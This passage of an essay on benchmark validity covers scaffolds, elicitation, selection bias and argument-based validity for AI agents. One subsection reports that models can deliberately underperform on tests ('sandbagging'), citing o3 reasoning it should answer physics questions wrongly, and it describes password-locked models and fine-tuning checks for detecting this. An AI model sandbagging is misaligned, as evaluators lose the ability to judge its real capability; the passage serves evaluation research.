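Researchers with no model of their own to sell have reached a similar position. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of clinical and hospital office tasks, define an agent as the pair $(m, h)$ of a model $m$ and a scaffold $h$. The scaffold consists of three procedures, $C_h$, $U_h$ and $T_h$. Let $s_t$ be the state at turn $t$, which includes the history, files and remaining budget. $C_h$ selects the part of the state that the model will see:

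$$c_t = C_h(s_t).$$

The model then responds with an action $a_t$, drawn from its distribution of possible responses to $c_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t).$$

$U_h$ carries out the action, collects the result and produces the next state, $s_{t+1}$. The cycle repeats until $T_h$ ends the run, and the scorer grades the whole sequence.

This notation describes both ARC-AGI-3 problems. If an interface discards private reasoning, its $U_h$ leaves that reasoning out of the next state, and if it truncates, its $C_h$ leaves out the oldest history. The model's response depends only on $c_t$, so a good idea that never gets into $c_t$ cannot affect the next move, however able the model is.

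Wang and colleagues also tested how much such choices matter in ordinary work. They built a simple scaffold, MH-Lab, whose features they could switch off one at a time. In one set of browser tasks, an agent might have to resolve a refused insurance claim using a patient-record system, an insurer's site and a fax service. On these tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of input space in 67 of 72 attempts when it had no summaries of older history, and its success rate fell by 39 percentage points. Removing the summaries made almost no difference on clinical calculations. The researchers had set a low input limit so that the summaries would be needed. At the models' normal limits, the product scaffolds in the study summarized history in only 2 to 5 percent of runs. Lost context therefore seems to be a serious problem for long tasks but a minor one for most others.

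In another experiment, the researchers hid the tools behind a search function, so a model had to find a tool and then run it through a general command called "tool_call". Models often found the right tool but called it by its own name, which the scaffold rejected. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 attempts at the clinical calculations. Qwen scored the same but used three times as many tokens. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored lower on all four kinds of task, with the largest drop on browser tasks. These failures came from a mismatch between the model and the scaffold, so it would be odd to blame either one alone.

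Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, describe such a mismatch as a burden that varies by model, since the same interface may be easy for one model and hard for another. If the burden exceeds what a model can handle, the score understates its ability. If the scaffold contains workflows written for the task, it supplies part of the solution. The researchers conclude that a score can be interpreted only together with the model, scaffold and task conditions that produced it, and cite Messick in support.

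Treating the agent as a pair of model and scaffold also accommodates products that use several models. In Guo and colleagues' definition, the model part of an agent may be a set of models with different abilities and prices, and the scaffold divides the work among them, so a score for such a product can't describe a single model.

None of this proves that a score *should* describe the model and scaffold together. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, whose audit of ComtradeBench appeared in the previous section, also start from the fact that scores depend on the scaffold, but conclude that a tester who wants to compare models should limit what the scaffold does. The two groups disagree about what a reader needs to learn from a score.

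### What a score for a pair can support

Some leaderboards, such as Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal, already report each result for a named model and agent program. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, explains that the choice of agent program can affect performance. Some of these programs also set the model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator cannot see or correct. The evaluator might therefore be unable to change the model while keeping everything else the same.

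Epoch AI charts every submitted run, but its leaderboard shows only the best pair for each model version. Although this makes the list easier to read, each row then describes the best result anyone has submitted with that model rather than a typical product. A model that twenty teams have tried has therefore had more chances at a high score than one tried by two.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) is a test of whole systems on office-style workflows. Each system gets the same files and instructions but keeps its own prompts, tools, memory and ways of recovering from errors. The scorer looks only at the files and application data that remain at the end:

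$$Q_i = g_i \sum_j w_{ij} x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if part $j$ of task $i$ passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. The safety factor $g_i$ is normally 1 but falls to 0 if the system tampered with protected files, disclosed sensitive data or did something forbidden. In one example, a system cleans a set of sales data correctly but writes an incomplete report. The report has a weight of 0.21, so the score is 0.79. Had the system leaked customer data on the way, the score would have been zero. This is close to how an employer would judge the work.

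A reader can conclude from scores like these that a certain version of a product does a certain share of this kind of work at a certain cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose a "valid completion rate", the share of attempts that end normally and leave something the scorer can read, whether or not it is correct. They also propose dividing the tokens used in all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes.

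Cost can change a buyer's decision. Suppose one product repairs 60 percent of bugs at 60 cents per attempt, and another repairs 66 percent at $1.32. Each successful repair costs $1 with the first product and $2 with the second, so a buyer with thousands of minor bugs may reasonably choose the first despite its lower score.

The buyer still doesn't know which product contains the more capable model. The second product's scaffold might have raised its score by ten points while its model lowered the score by four, and the six-point gap alone doesn't show this. A company that plans to put one of the models into its own scaffold therefore learns little from the comparison. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, note that people read the same score as a fact about a model, as a sign of the field's progress and as a guide to which agent to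 deploy. They consider only the last reading well defined.

The limit also matters for safety. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends reporting performance, resource use and safety for the pair. It cites preliminary experiments by OpenAI in which a model's measured tendency to compromise computer systems outside its task could be more than a hundred times lower with the production scaffold and system prompt than in OpenAI's research setup. The lower figure is the relevant one for customers, but it would be dangerously reassuring to anyone who runs the same model without those protections.

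### Engineering budgets and tuned scaffolds

Critics object that scores for systems as used reflect engineering budgets, and this is the main reason others prefer a shared interface. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in public leaderboards, where teams with different budgets built the scaffolds and nobody can tell which components account for the differences in scores.

Customers have little reason to object when the scaffold raises a system's score, since the product works better whatever the reason. A better scaffold does not always require a large budget, either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from fifteen to two and its success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent. But they accept the argument for scoring the whole system only for decisions about deployment. For comparisons between models, they want every score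 to come with a "Harness Card" that lists the scaffold's tools, context handling, retry rules, checks and permissions. The card would at least show readers that two systems differ in more than the model, although it would not show how much each difference affects the score.

A scaffold tuned to the benchmark is a more serious problem. If a company builds one scaffold for the leaderboard and sells another, the score describes a system that no customer uses.

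The obvious remedy is to test products as their makers release them. Wang and colleagues did this with five scaffolds, making only a few changes that the study required. Scores from such tests include the effects of any bad default settings. In a separate check on twelve browser tasks, the researchers turned off tool search in one of the scaffolds, Hermes, and Qwen's success rate rose from 17 to 50 percent. On this view, 17 percent is the right score for Hermes as released, because a customer who keeps the default settings should expect a similar result.

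François Chollet of ARC Prize proposed a different rule in his response to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder. He rules out scaffolds that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allows general API settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for the benchmark. Retained reasoning and compaction qualify, while ARC Prize's own program for replaying human games clearly doesn't. Chollet concedes that using different settings for different companies raises "a potential parity issue", but accepts this as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

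General availability matters because a feature that thousands of developers use has to work on many kinds of task. For similar reasons, ARC Prize requires the commercial APIs it tests to earn more than $10 million a month, on the grounds that commercial use discourages overfitting to a benchmark. When it verifies outside submissions to ARC-AGI-3, it requires their scores on public and hidden games to be within 15 percentage points. This should catch a scaffold that has memorized the public games, but it could miss one whose prompt explains how ARC games usually work, because the hidden games follow the same format.

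Some systems have parts on both sides of Chollet's line. Strands Agents presents its scaffold as the one developers use in production, but the code it published for ARC-AGI-3 adds a file that stores the game board and a prompt that specifies the format of the moves. Any program that plays the games needs some knowledge of that format, so a tester has to judge how much game-specific help to allow.

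Test preparation is even harder to distinguish from product improvement on coding benchmarks. Few people would pay for a product that plays ARC games, so a feature that helps only with those games is easy to recognize as test preparation. Claude Code and Codex are built for software work, which SWE-bench also tests. If their developers study failed SWE-bench tasks and improve the product, the changes may both tune it to the test and help customers. A tester could check how much of the improvement carries over by running the released version on recent bugs from projects that the developers had not used.

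## The view that a score should describe the most a model can do

On this view, a tester should try as hard as an attacker would to get a model to succeed before reporting its score. An attacker won't keep the default settings, and may try dozens of prompts, write a special scaffold and pay for very long runs. Someone judging whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack therefore needs to know more than a buyer, who wants to know how well the product works in ordinary use.

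Lee Cronbach's textbook on psychological testing distinguishes maximum performance from typical performance. An applicant taking a typing test knows that speed and accuracy count, so she types as well as she can for five minutes, and the result shows her maximum performance. Her typical performance is her average speed over a month in the office, which may be much lower. The applicant supplies the effort herself. How close a model comes to its maximum depends largely on elicitation, because the tester chooses the prompt, the tools and the length of the run.

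### Why a low score can mislead

These evaluators fear mistakenly concluding that a model is safe because it failed a badly run test. Developers' safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, so a score that is too low can lead a company to release a model without safeguards it needs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argues in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that evaluators should therefore test at the upper limit of a model's abilities.

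METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, regularly draws conclusions about risk from such scores. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models and estimated its horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. If a poor scaffold had held the model back, the estimate would have been falsely reassuring.

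In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) aims for a score that represents what people could get from the model with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Thieves could retrain a stolen model. Even if nobody can steal it, thousands of users will try prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of. METR also wants to guard against a developer adjusting a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder to do.

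Government guidance now covers elicitation too. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as a draft for public comment. A network of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, built on that draft in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network wants scoring to be the same for every model, but it allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its abilities.

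### The best score over a stated set

"The most a model can do" needs a limit, or it means nothing. ARC Prize's replay program scores 100 percent on the public games whatever model is attached to it, so the maximum over all possible software is always perfect. The evaluator has to state which scaffolds, prompts, tools and budgets are allowed. Let $K$ be that set of configurations, and let $\theta_k$ be the model's long-run success rate on the chosen kind of task in configuration $k$. The target is then

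$$\theta^*(K) = \max_{k \in K} \theta_k .$$

Adding configurations to $K$ can raise this number but never lower it, so it is a lower bound on what the same model could do with a larger set, including one with scaffolds that haven't been invented yet.

The choice of $K$ depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. UK AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A set that represents an amateur with a hundred dollars would be too small for a government agency. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) list what $K$ might include beyond the base model: more computing during the task, better systems around the model, and restricted assets that most people can't obtain. An estimate that leaves out restricted assets may still be sound for the amateur.

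A measured score also depends partly on chance. If a model solves 30 of 50 new tasks, its observed rate is 60 percent, but the normal approximation gives 95 percent confidence only that its true rate is above about 49 percent.

### How much elicitation adds

The clearest recent gains come from letting models work longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts at every task in each of two feedback conditions. They used one simple scaffold throughout, raised the token limits, summarized old history when the context filled up and let models submit again after a first answer. The average gains over the budgets that published tests commonly use were very uneven:

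| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

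The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and its spread is almost as large as the gain. The size of a gain also depends on the starting point. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, reports a rise of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks, measured from 1 million tokens, whereas the table starts from the top of the range that testers already use. A large "elicitation gain" may only mean that the original test set a low token limit.

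A low token limit can understate what a model can do on cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI also found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon on narrow cyber tasks, measured at an 80 percent success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks matter most for a time horizon.

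Evidence on scaffolds is less consistent. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that call for web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools, which may explain part of the gap. Because a gap between best and worst can't be negative, chance alone produces one even among identical scaffolds.

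On coding tasks, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of only 0 to 8 points in pass rates within a model, although the tokens used per solved task differed up to fortyfold. METR also found little difference when it tested whether developers' coding products would beat its own scaffolds, as reported in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a plain loop of action and result, and GPT-5 in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and has copies of the model rate them. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. To see how far chance could explain any difference, METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

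METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 to 32 million to check whether a shortage of tokens had handicapped it, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained for Codex, and it describes its adaptations of both products as rough. Both products are designed for a human user who checks in from time to time, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. So a scaffold that a company has optimized for its own models does not necessarily bring out their best performance on an unattended test.

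Some of the easiest gains come from fixing the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the records of agents on τ-bench's airline tasks. They concluded that because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, testers had understated by nearly half how often leading agents succeed on five out of five attempts. They also cite a scoring bug that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on METR's own task suite by 16 percent, a loss that better prompting would not have recovered.

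### Picking the best score

Searching for the maximum has a statistical cost. Suppose an evaluator tries ten configurations, and each would solve 60 percent of such tasks in the long run. The evaluator runs each configuration once on 50 tasks and reports the highest score. If every success is independent, the standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069 .$$

The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore about

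$$0.60 + 1.54 \times 0.069 \approx 0.71 .$$

The report would overstate the model's success rate by nearly 11 points, even though the search found no real improvement. The bias would rise to about 17 points with a hundred configurations and fall to about 3.4 points with ten configurations and 500 tasks.

The bias is smaller when the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose all ten configurations always solve the same 20 tasks, never solve another 10 and have an even chance on each of the remaining 20. Their true rate is still 60 percent, but chance affects the results on only 20 tasks, and the expected overstatement drops to about 7 points.

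The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and report its score on another. Luck on the first set affects which one wins but not the winner's score on the second set, so its expected score there is 60 percent. That score is still noisy, with a standard error of 6.9 points if the second set also has 50 tasks. Rerunning the winner on the original tasks is a weaker check, because it removes the luck of the first run but not any advantage from prompts that happen to fit those tasks.

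When the configurations really do differ, the evaluator may pick the wrong one. Write $X_k$ for the score of configuration $k$ on the first set, $\hat{k}$ for the winner and $Y_{\hat{k}}$ for its score on the second. Then

$$E[Y_{\hat{k}}] \;\le\; \max_k \theta_k \;\le\; E[\max_k X_k] .$$

On average, the held-out score is at or below the true maximum, and the best score from the search is at or above it. The held-out score therefore suits a claim that the model can perform at least that well. For a decision about safety, however, underestimating the model's capability is the more dangerous error, so the evaluator should publish both scores.

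NAAIMES calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score, and recording every setting tried. It treats these percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more. Many agent benchmarks are too small to split this way. A 50-task benchmark would leave 10 to 15 tasks for the final score, and with 12 tasks, a score of 60 percent has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

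The same problem can arise within a single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and gave credit if any of them was correct. If a model has a 5 percent chance of guessing an answer each time and its guesses are independent, twenty guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. Such feedback is realistic for someone breaking into a computer, who can see whether the attack worked, but not for a doctor asking for a diagnosis. Crediting the best of many answers would overstate the help the doctor receives.

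### Searches that stop too soon or favour one model

No evaluator can try every way of running a model. UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model still completes harder tasks as its computing budget grows. If it doesn't, that is a good reason to stop adding tokens, but a better scaffold might still raise the score. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggests having another team try to improve it.

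METR (2024) recommends a safety margin for capability that testing has not uncovered. It says later improvement could come from the developer's own work before the next evaluation or from outsiders, particularly if they steal the model. For example, an evaluator who measures a horizon of 3 hours and has seen extra effort double horizons in the past might treat the model as though its horizon were 6 hours. The factor is hard to choose. A margin of two would have missed most of the sevenfold rise, from 2 to 14 hours, on UK AISI's cyber tasks.

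A model may look more capable than its rivals because evaluators put more effort into it. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original time-horizon study and did less for the others. The usual reply is to give each model the same number of configurations, tokens and hours of expert work. McFadyen and colleagues likewise recommend comparing models at matched computing budgets. Equal effort does not guarantee equally good elicitation, since engineers may already know how one model family tends to behave. But a decision about a single model doesn't require equal effort. If one model is close to a danger threshold and another is far below it, the evaluator should put more effort into the first.

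### Models that underperform on purpose

Cronbach's distinction depends on the assumption that a person taking a test of maximum performance wants to do well. A model might deliberately underperform, which evaluators call "sandbagging". This threatens validity because the low score then doesn't measure the model's ability.

UK AISI found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when a prompt tells them to. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should answer incorrectly. The quoted log does not include an instruction to underperform. In another log, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. These cases are reason to check for strategic underperformance, but they do not establish how often it lowers scores. Evaluators can detect it by reading logs only when the model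 writes down its intention.

Fine-tuning offers a check that depends less on the model's cooperation. The evaluator briefly trains the model on correct solutions to similar tasks, then tests it again on new ones. A large improvement after so little training suggests that the model already had the ability. METR suggests testing this procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators recover the ability without the password, the procedure can defeat at least that form of concealment.

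When elicitation recovers nothing, the result is harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model might do better with strategies unlike those in human demonstrations, or might need more examples than the evaluator has. It calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

Even a model that sandbags can do at least what it did in the test, so its score remains a lower bound. But the evaluator loses the reason for thinking that the true maximum is close to that score. A safety margin based on how much cooperative models improved with extra effort from evaluators doesn't estimate how much an uncooperative model is holding back.

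## The view that validity belongs to the claim, not the test

If a model may be sandbagging, its score is good evidence that it can do at least that well but poor evidence that it can do no better. On the fourth view, every score supports some conclusions better than others, so nobody can call a benchmark valid or invalid without saying what they want to conclude from it, and each conclusion needs its own argument.

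The view comes from educational testing. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes that evaluators first write out the inferences that lead from a test-taker's responses to the conclusion, with the assumptions behind each one. They then check whether this argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible, requiring more support for more ambitious conclusions.

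Kane's approach also made validation more manageable. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, an article from Cambridge Assessment, recalls that Messick seemed to require every kind of evidence for every test, which would have taken "monumental effort". With Kane's approach, an evaluator collects evidence only for the assumptions behind a particular conclusion. Health researchers have adopted the approach too. In *The argument-based approach to validity*, Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) object to the common demand for "a valid measure", because people may respond differently to the same health questionnaire in different contexts.

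### From 38 passes to a decision

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences. Scoring turns what the test-taker did into a score. Generalisation treats the score as an estimate of how the test-taker would perform across the test setting, including on tasks the test left out. Extrapolation extends that estimate to real-world performance, and the implications inference applies the result to a decision.

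Suppose an agent, made up of one model and one scaffold, attempts 63 tasks in a computer terminal. One task is to repair a web server that won't start, and another is to set up a nightly backup. A script inspects the machine after each attempt. The agent passes 38 tasks, or 60 percent.

Even the claim that the agent did 38 tasks correctly is an inference, because it assumes that the scripts are right. To check, an experienced administrator could inspect all 63 machines. Suppose she finds that the scripts passed three incorrect solutions, including a backup job that runs every night but saves an empty file, and rejected two correct ones because a file had an unexpected name. The corrected total is 37, so the overall score hardly changes, but a claim about backups in particular might change a great deal.

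The scoring rule also limits what anyone can claim about how the agent works. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that a benchmark may record everything an agent does and still score only whether it succeeded. Such a score supports a different claim from one that also measures risk or recovery from mistakes. For example, the agent might have repaired the web server by deleting a month of logs to free disk space. If the script checks only that the server is running, that attempt passes, so the 38 passes are not evidence that the agent works carefully.

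The next claim is that the agent would pass about 60 percent of *similar* tasks. If the 63 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.603 \times 0.397}{63}} \approx 0.062,$$

or about 6 points. A 95 percent interval extends roughly 12 points either way, from 48 to 72 percent.

Few benchmarks meet that condition. Truong and Koyejo observe that builders often use whatever data is convenient instead of sampling from a specified domain. The tasks may also resemble one another. Suppose the 63 tasks are nine groups of seven variants, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the score is then $1 + 6 \times 0.3 = 2.8$ times as large, which raises the standard error to about 10 points and widens the interval to 20 points either way. To support this claim, the evaluator needs a description of the pool and of how the tasks were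 selected from it. Results on tasks written after the model's training ended would help too, because the standard error doesn't account for the model having already seen some tasks.

Suppose someone now claims that the model would do as well in another scaffold. The scaffold is one more condition to generalise over, and the evaluator has tried only one. If a model's true pass rate varies between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 5 points, and this variation is independent of the luck in choosing tasks, the score estimates the model's average over such scaffolds with a standard error of

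$$\sqrt{6.2^2 + 5^2} \approx 8 \text{ points}.$$

Ten times as many tasks would reduce this only to about 5.4 points. The evaluator can't estimate the 5 points from a single scaffold, so this claim requires running the same tasks in several scaffolds.

A claim that the agent can do a system administrator's work requires extrapolation from the test. The test tasks state what is wrong or what the agent should build, and they run on machines that nobody depends on. An administrator often has to find out which of six complaints points to the real fault and ask a colleague whether a change is safe, while keeping other services running. To support the claim, the evaluator would need a study of what administrators do and a trial of the agent on some of that work. For example, the agent could work through 100 past requests from a real company, with administrators grading the results. If it resolved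 only 35, the 60 percent score would still be correct for terminal tasks but would be a poor guide to the job.

A decision to deploy the agent depends on what happens when it fails, which the pass rate doesn't show. Suppose the evaluator reads all 63 logs and finds that the agent never destroyed any data. If the attempts are independent, the highest rate of destructive errors that is still consistent with this at 95 percent confidence is

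$$1 - 0.05^{1/63} \approx 0.046.$$

A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a month could therefore not rule out 46 destructive errors a month. It would need many more trials, or safeguards such as backups and a person who approves risky commands. The same score might justify deployment, but only with those safeguards.

Benchmark builders can't supply all this evidence, since they don't know what an outage would cost each company. School testing has the same problem. The Center for Assessment's *Recommendations to Support the Validity of Claims in NGSS Assessment*, written for Washington State's science test, proposes dividing claims into tiers that follow Kane's inferences. Some claims come directly from the test a pupil took, but most others need evidence that no single version of a test can provide. The terminal agent benchmark's builders could reasonably take responsibility for scoring and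 generalising to similar tasks, and leave extrapolation and the deployment decision to the company, as long as they say so.

### What an evaluator should write down

Salaudeen and colleagues adapt the approach to AI by asking how far a claim goes beyond the measurement. The evaluator first writes down the claim and whether it concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct. The evaluator then states whether the test measured that criterion or construct. If it measured something else, the evaluator must say whether the measurement supports the claim directly or only through a construct.

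Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as their worked example. If a system does well on GPQA, the narrowest claim is that it can answer such multiple-choice questions. To support that claim, the evaluator mainly has to show that GPQA covers the relevant topics and that the result holds in other settings where people will apply the claim. A broader claim, that the system can answer scientific questions generally, also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict some outside standard, such as results on real graduate examinations. The claim that the system can reason in general needs much more evidence. The evaluator has to show that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning, and has to separate reasoning from specialised knowledge and memory. They find that the evidence in the original GPQA paper does not settle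 either point.

They would also let a company use terminal scores only to predict how many support requests an agent will resolve, without a theory of the ability behind the scores. The company would have to show that the scores predict this, using results from several agents on both the test and the requests.

Salaudeen and colleagues also want a record of the decision:

- how much remaining risk each party will accept, settled in advance;
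- the scope of the claim, with the places where the evidence is weak and the risks that nobody has resolved;
- a standard of evidence that rises with the possible harm, up to independent replication for something like medical triage;
- the outcome of a joint review by developers, subject experts, outside auditors and others;
- the decision and the reasons for it, made public, with a named owner for any further work.

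In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) want the evaluator to define the concept explicitly before choosing any tasks or scorers. Their example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then lists things an observer could find in a text, such as a comparison between a group and an animal. The evaluator also specifies how to combine the observations into a measurement, in this case by adding up the occurrences. These steps should be complete before the evaluator decides whether experts, crowdworkers or a classifier will do the counting.

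A written definition lets people without technical training take part in the argument. In the example, someone with a disability might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". If the definition for the terminal test were "restores a Linux server to a stated condition without interrupting other services", a working administrator could object, without reading any test scripts, that it leaves out deciding which fault to fix first.

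The definition also helps evaluators find out why two measurements disagree. If the scripts pass 38 attempts and a panel of administrators, using the same definition, passes 25, at least one of the two is applying the definition badly. If a different benchmark for system administration gives the agent 40 percent, the cause is harder to identify, because the two benchmarks may differ in how they define the work as well as in how they measure it.

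Wallach and colleagues ask evaluators to specify the population the concept applies to and how they sampled from it. Evaluators should publish the definition, the measuring instruments and the checks they made alongside every set of measurements, and repeat the checks when they use an instrument in a new context. For the terminal agent, a new context might be Windows servers or a much longer time limit.

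Wallach and colleagues start from a concept and develop a test for it. Salaudeen and colleagues accept this approach but also allow starting from an existing score and asking what claims it can support. They argue that nobody could build a separate evaluation for every claim. Benchmark builders can use the first approach, but a buyer looking at a finished leaderboard can use only the second.

### The earlier views as claims

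If validity depends on the claim, the three earlier views no longer compete to say what every score should describe. Each fits one kind of claim, and what counts as irrelevant changes with the claim:

| Claim | Irrelevant to this claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A does these tasks better than model B | Work the scaffold does for the model; an interface that happens to suit one of them | Both models in shared scaffolds that leave the claimed decisions to the model |
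| This product completes about 60 percent of such tasks for its customers | Prompts and settings that exist only in the test | The released version with its usual settings, on fresh tasks |
| Nobody with this budget could get the model to complete much more than 60 percent | Weak prompts, low limits, deliberate underperformance | A wide search over stated configurations, with checks for hidden ability |

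Suppose five of the agent's 25 failed runs stopped at a token limit. If customers have the same limit, these are ordinary failures of the product. If customers don't, the evaluator should rerun the five tasks without it. The five runs provide almost no evidence about the most anyone could achieve, because the model might have completed all of them with more tokens, which would raise its score to 43 of 63, or 68 percent. To compare the model with another, the evaluator needs to know whether the other model also reached the limit, and whether the claim is about what the models can do with the limit or without it.

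Someone who holds one of the earlier views can accept this analysis and still insist that their claim is the one that matters, but they can no longer call a score invalid just because it is used to support a different claim. A practical dispute remains about leaderboards, which usually show scores without stating what claim they support. An organisation that publishes a leaderboard has to decide which interpretation of the scores to support, and the argument-based approach doesn't specify which one to choose.

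### Does the ability have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. They reject the idea that validity depends on how well people can defend an interpretation. A mercury thermometer was valid by their definition even before anyone had a good theory of heat, because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand.

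In an earlier paper, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh distinguished what it *means* for a test to be valid from how people can know that it is, how they should investigate it and when they should use the scores. They complained that theorists had neglected the first question in favour of the other three. Kane's procedure tells an evaluator how to investigate a claim and when to accept it, but a careful argument can persuade everyone and still be wrong. Suppose the solutions to the 63 tasks were in the model's training data and nobody had found out. The evaluators might have an excellent argument that the score reflects skill, even though the model was mostly remembering the solutions. Borsboom and colleagues would say that the test was never a valid measure of that model's skill, even if the evaluators had good reason to believe it was.

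Under this definition, no test can validly measure "terminal ability" if success in a terminal depends on a dozen separate skills that vary independently, because there is then no single ability to measure. Correlation isn't enough to make a test valid either. Models with more training may do better both in a terminal and on law examinations, so terminal scores could predict law scores quite well. The terminal test still wouldn't measure legal skill, because legal skill plays no part in producing the scores.

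One reply is that many useful claims don't mention an attribute. A prediction that the agent will pass about 60 percent of similar tasks requires a good sample of tasks, but it doesn't require a hidden quantity that causes the agent to pass. The causal requirement applies to claims that name an ability, such as "this model is good at system administration". Salaudeen and colleagues already consider these claims the hardest to support.

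For claims about abilities, the two approaches can be combined. Truong and Koyejo set out a measurement in the form that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used for arguments. In their example, the data are that a model answered 47 of 60 questions correctly, and the claim is that it has an ability of 2.3 on some scale. Moving from the data to the claim requires a warrant, which is that the test measures this ability and the scoring correctly converts answers into ability. Backing, such as the fact that experts wrote the questions or that estimates stay stable when the questions change, makes the warrant more credible but does not make it true. On this reading, Borsboom and colleagues state what has to be true for the warrant to hold, and Kane describes how to decide whether to believe it.

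The causal requirement also suggests an experiment. If an evaluator could raise a model's skill at system administration and change nothing else, the model's score on a valid test should go up. Truong and Koyejo concede that such interventions are rare. Training on terminal tasks, for example, may improve both a model's skill and its familiarity with the test's format.

It is even harder to show that the attribute exists. Truong and Koyejo describe three readings of the statement that a model has an ability of 2.3. The number may be the average score the model would get over many repetitions of equivalent tests, or the model's position on an underlying scale that exists apart from any test. It may also just summarise a set of responses that influence one another but have no common cause. Researchers often can't tell from the data which reading is right. Only the second describes the kind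 of attribute that Borsboom and colleagues require, so an evaluator who accepts their definition may have to make decisions about the system without settling whether the test is valid.

### Can someone argue for any score?

A more practical worry is that a determined developer can construct an argument for almost any score. Suppose a developer sees the 38 passes and then announces that its agent works at the level of a junior administrator. It points out, perhaps correctly, that experts wrote the tasks, the score was stable over five runs and an early customer was pleased.

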